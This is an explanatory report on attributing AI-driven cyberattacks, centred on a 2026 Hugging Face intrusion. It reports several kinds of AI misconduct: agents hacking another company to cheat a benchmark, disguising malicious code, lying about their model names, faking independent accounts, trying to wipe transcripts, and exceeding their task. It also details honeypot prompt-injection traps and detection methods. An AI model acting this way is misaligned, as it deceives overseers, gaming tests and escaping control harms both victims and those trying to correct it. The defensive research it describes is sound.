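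Even when investigators have fully identified the source of an attack, it may be unclear who is legally responsible. *Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2019) separates technical attribution, which locates the attacker, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility to a state or another actor, and from a government's political decision to blame someone. Schnader warned that an AI acting without direction could make it harder to link an attack to a person or state. The incidents of 2026 partly support this warning. Investigators could identify the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but they found no one who had ordered the attack. Schnader worried mainly about a harder case, in which an AI runs across many computers and has no identifiable operator.

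### Testing the five explanations on Hugging Face's evidence

Heuer's method can show what it was reasonable to believe about the Hugging Face attack on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI came forward. The left column below lists what Hugging Face had published by then, and the other columns are the five rival explanations. The ratings are judgements, and another analyst might change a few.

| Published evidence | By hand | Misuse | Malfunction | Overreach or cheating | Seeking power |
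|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software apparently built on a harness for AI security research | Strongly against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes, with control channels that moved by themselves | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| A malicious dataset used to get in, then stolen credentials, then movement into several clusters | Fits | Fits | Strongly against | Fits | Fits |
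| Access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No tampering found in public models or software packages | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| Some activity that appeared to be a decoy | Fits | Fits | Against | Weakly against | Fits |

The evidence practically excluded two explanations: a person hacking without an AI, and a malfunction alone. The harness was evidence against the first because it is software for running an AI. The number of actions alone would not have ruled it out, since people have long used scripts to carry out thousands of actions. A malfunction could have helped to start the attack, for example by leaving a sandbox open, but it would not explain how the attacker got from a malicious dataset to stolen credentials and then into other clusters, with each step making the next one possible.

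The other three explanations remained possible. The evidence against an AI seeking power is weak. Such an AI might have wanted to alter software that thousands of other organisations download, but it might also have preferred to stay hidden. The access to datasets and credentials fits every explanation, so it does not help to choose between them.

An analyst who simply counted the entries would have wrongly chosen misuse, which has no entries against it. Only the decoy activity separates misuse from overreach, and Hugging Face mentioned that activity without describing it. Calling it a decoy already assumes that the attacker meant to deceive, but hundreds of agents trying ideas that led nowhere might have left very similar traces. Without that row, misuse and overreach are tied, so Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July supported at most high confidence that an AI had acted, and no firm view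 on whether a person had directed it.

The method can only compare explanations that someone has thought to include, as Hugging Face's own guesses illustrate. Before 2026, many analysts would not have listed an AI cheating on a test, so misuse would have seemed almost proven. A matrix also leaves out how common each explanation is to begin with, and including that requires a calculation with probabilities.

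Hugging Face reported only later that the agents had been interested in test-related datasets. That interest would have been evidence against the attacker being either a power-seeking AI or an ordinary thief, but a person could still have ordered the cheating. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated on 27 July that "No human directed the attack", but by then OpenAI had come forward.

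### Would an AI pretend to be someone else?

An AI that wanted to avoid blame might not need an elaborate disguise. Hugging Face suspected misuse even though the agents had apparently not tried to frame anyone. As long as investigators assume a person is behind every attack, an AI only has to avoid leaving evidence that it acted alone.

Whether an AI would go further and pose as a known criminal group or a state probably depends on what it would lose if people recognised it. An agent trying to pass a test has little to gain from framing North Korea. An AI attempting a takeover would have a much stronger reason, because its developers could shut it down or retrain it if they recognised a failed attempt as its work. Some agents in the 2026 incidents invented identities or worked on falsifying their own transcripts, but there seems to be no known case of an AI posing as an established criminal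 group or a state.

Copying the superficial features of another group's work would be fairly easy, because security companies publish detailed reports on the tools and habits of the groups they follow. Talos notes that the file names and wiping method that pointed to Lazarus were already public. An AI might also be less likely than a hurried person to leave the forgery out of one copy by mistake.

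A convincing imitation would be much harder, because it would have to hold up in all three of Rid and Buchanan's layers at once. The forged Rich header failed because it didn't match the program around it. Similarly, a supposed ransom gang that never tried to collect money would look odd, as would a supposed state attack on something the state has no reason to want. The imitation would also have to continue after the attack became public, because investigators can study how hackers react to exposure. The operators of Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report, while the Chinese group that the security company Mandiant exposed in 2013 went quiet for 41 days and then returned.

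People planning an operation talk to each other, so an intelligence agency with good access to the accused government might notice that there is no trace of anyone ordering or discussing the attack. That would be only weak evidence that the government was not involved, since careful planners also leave few traces.

The disguise would be most likely to fail at the company running the model, because evidence planted on a victim's computers does not change the developer's record of what the AI did. To remove that risk, the AI would also have to falsify that record or run on computers its developer does not control.

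People can also exploit this confusion by blaming an AI for attacks they ordered. Talos warned that each wrong attribution gives attackers something to hide behind, and undirected attacks by AI give them a new excuse. A government or company could order an attack and, if it was traced to them, say it was a test that got out of hand. The techniques, servers and even the model might look the same in both cases, so investigators would need to find out what the agent had been told to do.

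## Signs that an AI is acting, and signs that a person is directing it

A victim's logs can sometimes show that an AI carried out an attack, but they rarely show whether a person directed the AI. Investigators can easily mistake evidence on one point for evidence on the other.

### What an AI leaves in the logs

Speed is the most obvious sign that an AI is acting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which its Claude models sent thousands of requests at the peak, several per second, while working on several targets at once. Nobody can type that fast, but simple scanning programs can be even faster, so a victim who saw only the speed could conclude only that some program was at work. Anthropic says the speed proves that the model was working autonomously, but the company could also see how its model was being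 used.

Simple scanners send much the same requests to every machine, while an AI agent can read an error message and adjust its next attempt. Investigators should therefore look for speed and adaptation together, since a person is unlikely to work that fast and a fixed script is unlikely to adapt.

Adaptation without speed is harder to interpret. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises a test with a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers set up to attract attackers. One visitor sent 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between tools, tried fake passwords hidden in a web page's comments and changed its approach midway. The researcher thought it was an AI agent. The requests came in bursts, which would fit a model pausing to work out its next step. But a person could easily send three requests a minute, and a skilled hacker might have done everything else the visitor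 did.

AI agents can also work through the night. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But scheduled scripts also run all night and human teams can work in shifts, so long hours are better evidence of an AI when the attacker keeps making new decisions at the same pace throughout.

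Language models sometimes make things up, which can leave odd traces. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. A victim might see made-up credentials as attempts to log in to an account that never existed. Password-guessing programs also try accounts that don't exist, but they usually work through lists of common names. An invented account name that followed the victim's own naming scheme would be a stronger sign of a language model.

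Models also tend to explain what they are doing. Claude kept structured notes on the services it had found and the data it had taken, though such notes normally stay with the attacker. A victim is more likely to find a script with tidy comments explaining each step. Such a script is weak evidence that an AI carried out the attack, because a human hacker can ask a chatbot to write it and run it by hand.

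### Palisade's decoy servers

A more direct test is to plant text that only a language model is likely to act on. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes such a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. Palisade adapted a standard honeypot, a program that imitates a poorly protected server, and ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries. It used names such as gov-defense-dev.il to attract attackers.

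They then hid instructions, called prompt injections, in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. One of them mentioned a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program would not interpret this, but a language model could answer "Washington". The server then displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals, which they hoped would lead an agent to reveal its instructions.

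A curious person could also answer the planted text, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies. Their own test agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type a response. They classed a visitor that followed the planted text as a potential AI agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed AI agent.

In about three months, the servers of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the honeypot's creators, gives an earlier count of seven potential agents, only one of them confirmed. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Potential agents made up roughly one attempt in a million in both periods. The 14 came from only seven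 internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

Most of the simple bots that visited Palisade's system also responded within 1.7 seconds, so a defender relying on timing alone could have mistaken millions of bot visits for AI. The planted text can produce false positives too. In one session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person.

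The honeypot could also miss agents. An agent that ignored the planted text was not counted, even if it behaved strangely in other ways. The time limit was based on tests of GPT-4o, but a newer model that reasons at length before each command might take as long as a person. The low counts are therefore only weak evidence that AI attacks were rare.

### Traps that identify the model

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested planted text on newer models by hiding a message that asked attacking agents which model they were. No agent gave its true name in any of the 30 runs, and all five models recognised the message as a prompt injection. The agents still sent 27 replies, some empty and some with a false name, so planted text can reveal that an attacker is a language model. But it can also alert the attacker. In 12 of the 21 runs where nothing else had revealed the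 experiment, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they asked for the information as a routine step towards something the agent was trying to get. One decoy service offered access keys for electricity substations. To get them, an agent had to state its model's name to open a session, then write several short documents, such as a note on how to undo a change. The researchers identified the model from the stated name or, if that was missing or obviously false, from its writing style. On the two traps that collected both a name and writing samples, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs.

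The agents often lied about their names without anyone telling them to. One agent running Grok-4.6 made 123 attempts to connect under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings, and gave its true name only once. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. An out-of-date model name in a log can therefore be a sign that a language model was connecting, but not of which model it was.

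Another trap identified the agent's software, or harness, rather than the model. It held one request open for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out. It also leaked passwords and tokens. Some harnesses partly mask these before the model reads them, so if an agent sent back a shortened token, that was a clue to its harness. Using such clues, the researchers identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

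An attacker can tell an agent to hide its identity. In one test, researchers told six models to give a false name. The models obeyed in 92% of runs, but their writing style still pointed to the right model in 77%. That test covered only one type of attack. In the main experiment, with 15 models and seven types of attack, writing style alone identified the right model in 45% of runs on one trap and 54% on the other.

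These traps help only a defender who has set them up in advance. They can identify a model by its style only if the defender has samples of its writing, which would be a problem with an unreleased model like the one that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Every attacker in the experiments was an AI, so the results do not show how often the traps would mistake a person or a simple bot for an AI. The results also do not show whether the traps can distinguish an AI acting on its own from one directed by a person, because the researchers ordered every attack. An agent acting without orders might have left the same fingerprint.

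### Two campaigns with people behind them

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how much an AI can do while people remain in charge. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a much looser arrangement on 30 July 2026. A hacker had connected the Chinese model DeepSeek to an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, which received commands through the messaging app Telegram.

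| | Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Single-prompt campaign, reported July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | People, who chose about 30 organisations | The agent |
| Human share of the work | An estimated 10–20%, including approval of key steps | One instruction, as far as the recovered session shows |
| Result of the AI's attacks | A handful of successful intrusions | No successful intrusions |
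| How the person's role came to light | Anthropic investigated the use of its own models | The agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files |

In the 2025 campaign, people approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database before a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

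These reviews could leave traces in a victim's logs, such as a pause just before the attacker exploits a weakness or removes data. Pauses that repeatedly ended during one country's working day would suggest that a person was giving approval. One or two pauses would be weak evidence, since an agent may also stall while waiting for computing capacity.

Even the AI's instructions could have misled an investigator. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. An investigator who read the transcript of only one task might have concluded that an authorised test had gone too far.

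The agent in the 2026 campaign had far more freedom. In a session on 7 May, it found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It tried to break in, failed because of the servers' settings and decided that the product was not worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 exposed servers in China. The agent probed about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not exploit them because their forms required a login. It scanned more than 50 others without success.

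The same hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. Unit 42's count of more than 460 targets covers both the manual and autonomous attacks, so it greatly overstates what the agent did alone.

*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, says that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42 is more cautious, saying only that it could not recover any operator input after the initial task. The hacker had deleted some files before Unit 42's researchers arrived, so the operator may have sent later messages that nobody has found.

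The owner of one of the n8n servers would have seen a request for the software's version and perhaps a failed attempt to use a form, neither of which would have revealed the Telegram message. Unit 42 found the hacker only because the agent, responding to a Telegram command, started a file server in the wrong directory, which exposed access keys, lists of targets and the agent's session logs. Someone who tells an agent to find something to hack has directed the attack, even without naming a target, so this was misuse. Without the agent's mistake, though, an investigator might have seen an AI choosing its own targets and concluded that nobody had sent it.

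### Evidence of a director

Investigators can look for a person in several places. The examples in this table come from Unit 42 and Anthropic's two reports.

| Evidence | Example | If the attack fails early |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The Telegram task that started the 2026 campaign | They exist, but the victim cannot see them |
| Accounts | Online names such as "JackPoterz", used by a suspected Russian spy | They may exist, but may be stolen or fake |
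| Payment | Rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 that one hacker claimed to have collected for reporting security flaws to companies the hacker had also extorted | Bills for servers or AI may exist, but there are no profits |
| Ransom or resale | Stolen data posted online to press a victim to pay, and a shop selling stolen card records | Usually none, because there is nothing to sell |
| Use of stolen data | Several days spent working out the design of a stolen drone vision system | None |

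The agent's instructions are usually the best evidence of whether a person directed it, but they are not always conclusive. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, distinguishes a user who orders a hack, a user whose vague instructions lead to one, and an agent that does something its operators could not reasonably have expected. To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's prompts and records of its permissions and of what people approved. They also need to know whether anyone ignored earlier warnings or switched off safeguards. A vague instruction is much more suspicious if the same agent had already broken into something.

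The owner of an AI account may not be the person directing the AI. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider's billing records would have led to the key's owner, who was another victim.

An account that looks human may be run by an AI. The agent that invented identities in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two GitHub accounts and used one to vouch for the other. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning that says it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second comment would look independent. AISI says the agent did this without specific prompting.

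Evidence of profit suggests that a person is involved, especially if it includes ransom negotiations or a shop. It is not conclusive, because an AI can also look for money, as Claude Mythos 5 did to buy a phone number.

The absence of signs of human direction, such as a ransom demand, is weaker evidence when an attack was stopped early. Suppose that criminals who steal a company's data demand money 80% of the time, and that an undirected AI never does. After a successful theft, the absence of a demand would be five times as likely from an undirected AI as from a criminal (100% against 20%), a likelihood ratio of five. If the company had blocked the attack before losing any data, neither attacker would have had anything to ransom. The absence of a demand would then be equally likely from both, a ratio of one, and would give no reason to prefer either explanation.

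Silence is also weak evidence that the attacker was not a spy, because spies do not normally demand money even after a successful theft. They use what they steal, but the victim may never find out. In the 2025 campaign, the operators apparently passed their access to other teams, which could have kept using it long after the first intrusion.

A lack of instructions can be strong evidence that nobody directed an attack, but only if the records are nearly complete. If a developer has all the agent's prompts and they contain only an unrelated task, it is unlikely that a person directed the attack. A victim who finds no instructions learns almost nothing, because the victim's logs would not normally contain them.

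### Why skill no longer points to a state

Investigators used to treat a highly skilled attack as a sign that a government was behind it, because few others could assemble the experts needed. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. The report describes a political activist using stolen keys, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people.

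In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which an individual could easily afford.

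The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result. But a criminal might get around the safeguards or wait for an openly published model with similar abilities. AISI found in 2026 that openly published models were closer to the best models in hacking ability than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps in ability.

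For now, an attack at the level of AISI's test would suggest access to one of the strongest models with its safeguards removed or bypassed. Developers and testers have such access, so investigators should consider hostile states but also ask AI companies what tests they are running.

An attack that requires the very highest level of skill would still be some reason to suspect a well-resourced team of people. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" problems in a test on real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones. However, a defender who blocks an attack early may never see enough of it to judge the attacker's skill.

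## Telling a goal-directed attack from a malfunction

When investigators know that an AI carried out an attack and have good evidence that nobody ordered it, they still need to find out whether the AI was pursuing a goal or a fault had led it into systems it should not have entered, because the remedy depends on the answer. Engineers can repair a fault, but a model that breaks into computers to get a particular result may find another way in after they close the first.

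### What counts as a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This view, known as the intentional stance, lets us talk about a machine's goals without settling whether it has a mind. An investigator using it would ask whether "it was trying to pass the test" predicts the entries in a log better than "a script was stuck in a loop".

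Prediction is not enough, because a system can produce a useful result by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that is after cheese and can learn of the change will start going left.

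A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about most AI systems trained by trial and reward, which stop adapting once training ends. A language-model agent, however, reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can adapt during an attack even though its weights stay the same.

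Defenders often run a version of this test unintentionally, because blocking an attacker changes what its actions achieve. In July 2026, Hugging Face rejected some of the OpenAI agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Wijk and colleagues found that agents responded by trying one relay server after another, including some chosen to make their traffic look like it came from home internet connections. A program stuck in a loop would have kept sending the same request from the same place.

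### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. The researcher first picks a possible goal, then works out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of skill, from hopeless to perfect, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The researcher keeps whichever level best predicts what the system did and compares it with blind chance:

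goal-directedness = the average of (log of the probability predicted from the goal − log of the probability by chance), added up over all the decisions

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of reaching the cheese gives that turn an 80% chance. The prediction's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each turn a 50% chance would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that turned at random would score zero.

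The scores are low because a single choice provides little evidence, but the evidence adds up quickly. The 80% mouse is about seven times as likely as a mouse turning at random to make eight correct turns out of ten. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is 1,024 times as likely as the random mouse to make ten correct turns out of ten. If the mouse had been stopped after three turns, the likelihood ratio could not have been higher than eight. Blocking an attack limits the evidence in the same way, although an attacker usually has more than two options at each step, so each choice can provide more evidence.

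Evidence of a goal is also stronger when the result is hard to reach by chance. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on a simulated agent crossing a small grid. As they enlarged the area that counted as success, the agent's score fell, because more ways of moving around would have ended there anyway. Similarly, an intruder reaching a server that every machine on the network connects to is little evidence of a goal, while reaching one private file among thousands is much stronger evidence.

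The formula is especially weak at telling attacks from malfunctions because it tests whether a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, and faults are rarely random. A stuck program that sends the same request forever is perfectly predictable, so it would get the highest possible score if the researcher took its goal to be sending that request. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and advise against measuring a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions. An investigator should therefore define the goal as an outcome, such as obtaining a file, and test whether it predicts the behaviour better than the particular fault that engineers suspect.

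Nobody can calculate the score from a log alone, because the method requires trying different behaviours in the same environment. A developer with a copy of the test environment might be able to do this. A victim could not, but could still use the measure as a guide to what makes evidence strong.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system, and that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A tennis player's behaviour, for example, may fit the goal of winning or of winning by a certain margin. The agents' aim in the Hugging Face attack is similarly ambiguous. It could be described as stealing solutions or studying the scoring, and iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* adds a third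 description, hiding a cheat they had already carried out.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour alone may never single out one of these descriptions. But an investigator trying to rule out a malfunction does not need to choose between them, because in all three the agents were trying to get a passing score, and none involves a fault.

Another of their examples is more troubling for investigators. A mouse searching a maze for cheese that isn't there looks the same as a mouse wandering about. The same can be true of an AI agent with an impossible task. In ExploitGym, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way. An agent searching for a permitted solution to one of these might have looked aimless, although it was pursuing its task as instructed.

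Examining a model's internals may help distinguish a goal-directed attack from a malfunction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent navigating a grid. They found that the model held a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves broadly fitted this map. They concluded that researchers need to examine models' internals as well as test their behaviour. Only someone with access to the weights can do this.

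### Signs in the logs

Without that access, investigators have to look for patterns that a goal would explain and a fault usually would not, though each pattern can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign of a goal | What a fault usually does | A fault that can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Several routes to one result | Keeps to one route | A program working through its built-in list of backup servers |
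| A new method after a block | Repeats the request that failed | Software that automatically switches to another address or protocol |
| Steps useful only for a later step | Takes steps that do not build on each other | An installation script run on the wrong machine, which creates accounts before it does anything else |
| Selective targets | Hits whatever is nearest, or everything | A wrongly set filter that picks out one kind of file or machine |
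| Concealment | Leaves its errors in plain view | A crash or automatic clean-up that deletes records |
| Accepting a cost for a later gain | Does damage that helps nothing | A scheduling error that stops one job and happens to free capacity for another |
| Stopping when the result is reached | Continues until it crashes or someone stops it | A time limit or expired password that takes effect at that moment |

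Software that switches automatically between servers will produce both of the first two of these signs, so an investigator should not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

A chain of steps is probably the sign of a goal-directed attack that a malfunction is least likely to produce. The agents went from a malicious dataset to stolen credentials and then to other Hugging Face machines, and no step would have improved a test score by itself. An installation script can also carry out a long chain of steps, but only if someone wrote them beforehand, so investigators can look for the script.

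Concealment is convincing evidence of a goal-directed attack, rather than a malfunction, when an agent's description of its action contradicts what the action does. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The description is suspicious only because of the code it was attached to, since an honest engineer might write the same words for real diagnostics.

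Missing records are much weaker evidence. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the containers (the isolated environments where the agents worked) sometimes reset themselves. Some agents had also tried to trigger a reset, which would have wiped recent entries from their transcripts. The investigators saw no evidence that this worked, but a gap in a transcript would look much the same whether or not the agent had caused the reset.

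When an agent knowingly takes a risk that ends its run, the result can look exactly like a malfunction. The agents were trying to find out whether they could force a container to restart with an easier version of its target program. One agent with little of its budget left volunteered to try and promised to report back, but never did. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Anyone who had only that agent's system log would have seen a program crash. The messages between agents show that it had accepted the risk so that others could learn from the result.

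The example also shows why investigators should look at the whole group of agents. Judged alone, the volunteer would seem to be acting against its goal, because it could gain very little for its own task. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that formal measures become impractical to calculate once agents respond to each other, and the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents.

The way an attack ends can also mislead defenders. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down before they could finish, but a defender could easily have concluded that the attackers had found what they were looking for.

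A goal-directed agent can also behave like a faulty program if it does not realise it has been blocked, because it then has no reason to try something else. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, one of them thought the resulting error meant the server was busy and decided to wait. Kenton and colleagues' test allows for this because it is based on how a system would behave if it knew what had changed.

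An attack can be goal-directed even if it was unnecessary. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text that would prove they had solved their tasks. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score without attacking anyone. An investigator who knew how the scoring worked might have dismissed the attack as senseless. It is more useful to ask whether the actions made sense given what the agents had read, which in this case included a research paper describing the test.

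### Why malfunction and misalignment overlap

Engineers and AI safety researchers use the word "malfunction" differently. In their playbook on loss of control, Stix and colleagues use it for two kinds of failure. One is misalignment, in which the AI's goals, and therefore its actions, differ from what people intended. The other is "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended for some other reason. For example, when users asked the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 what a certain rare string of letters referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". That mistake served no purpose. Investigators need the narrower sense of "malfunction", which covers only this second kind of failure.

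Misalignment may not look like a malfunction to a safety engineer. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from industries where accidents can kill. They note that traditional methods work best when investigators can trace an accident to a broken part, but an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. If training rewards a model for passing tests and the model cheats to pass one, an engineer may find no broken part.

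Investigators should therefore ask separately whether something broke and whether the AI's actions were aimed at a result. In the July attack, the answer to both was yes. The impossible tasks and the weaknesses in Artifactory, the package server, were faults, but they do not explain why agents planned an attack on another company.

One way to judge how much a fault contributed is to remove it and see what happens. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the agents' message board. It restarted its tests the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built another board. The old messages therefore cannot have caused the new agents to build theirs. But the repair was incomplete because agents could still write to the new server, so the episode does not show what they would have done without a shared space.

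Language models choose their words partly at random, so some failures involve neither a broken component nor a steady goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's errors into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (mistakes that differ between attempts). It defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error, which ranges from zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time to one when all its errors are inconsistent.

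The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times and found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They based that prediction on tests of models from 2025, which were mostly answering questions or writing code. In July 2026, hundreds of agents spent days pursuing much the same result, which is hard to describe as a random accident. But only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the message board. Steady pursuit of a forbidden result may be uncommon and still cause serious harm when a company runs that many agents.

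Counting how many agents did the same thing can't replace repeating a run. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but they had been reading the same messages, so they were not independent in the way that 30 separate attempts at a question are. Consistency also doesn't prove a goal, since a software bug can produce the same wrong result every time.

### Finishing a task or gaining power

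Once a malfunction looks unlikely, investigators need to know whether the AI was attempting a takeover, meaning that it sought lasting power, or was breaking rules to finish an assigned task. Breaking rules to finish a task is still dangerous, but the AI has a natural point at which to stop, while an AI seeking lasting power has no obvious one.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why a goal-directed attack and a malfunction are so hard to tell apart. If an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will appear at least as strongly directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. As they put it, an agent with a goal for next week must also have one for tomorrow. Stealing an administrator's password could be tomorrow's goal both for an agent that wants a better test score and for one that wants permanent control of a network, so the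 theft would look the same in either case.

A power-seeking agent may differ from a malfunctioning one by collecting resources its task does not need. Investigators can easily misjudge this, because an agent may not know in advance what it will need. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, but 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. Even so, the second figure suggests that agents often collect access for general use while pursuing a narrow task.

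An agent's behaviour is more informative once a resource turns out to be useless for its task. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs in the test. When the agents it had sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent seeking power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep its access to a company whose software and data many others use.

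Activity after the task has ended is another possible sign of power-seeking. It is stronger evidence if the agent starts something new than if an old process is still running, since people also forget to switch programs off. Investigators also need to check whose task has ended. Before submitting their answers and shutting down, several agents set up scripts that would later send information about the scoring program to the message board. Seen alone, such a script might look like an agent's attempt to keep operating after its task, but its purpose was to help other agents cheat on theirs.

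Resistance to shutdown would be more worrying, but an agent also has to keep running to finish an ordinary task. The agents in July built an automatic system to detect container resets and saved copies of their notes so that the notes would survive a reset. This could easily be mistaken for self-preservation, but the agents were also trying to cause resets because they hoped to swap in easier targets. Resistance would be much better evidence of power-seeking if it continued after the agent had finished its task or learned that someone had cancelled it.

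An attack stopped early may show none of these differences. The first stolen password is useful for almost any purpose, so its theft doesn't show whether the agent would have kept collecting more. If the task is unfinished, nobody can observe what the agent does after it. And an agent cannot resist a shutdown that it does not notice or that happens too quickly. The best available evidence would probably be preparation with no plausible use in the task, such as an attempt to copy the model's own weights to an outside server. Without that, investigators may be able to conclude firmly that the AI had a goal, but only tentatively what it would have done next.

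### METR's 44 incidents

The broadest collection of cases comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* dates METR's report on these cases to May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

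METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the limits of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, then ranks the incidents within each tier.

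Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

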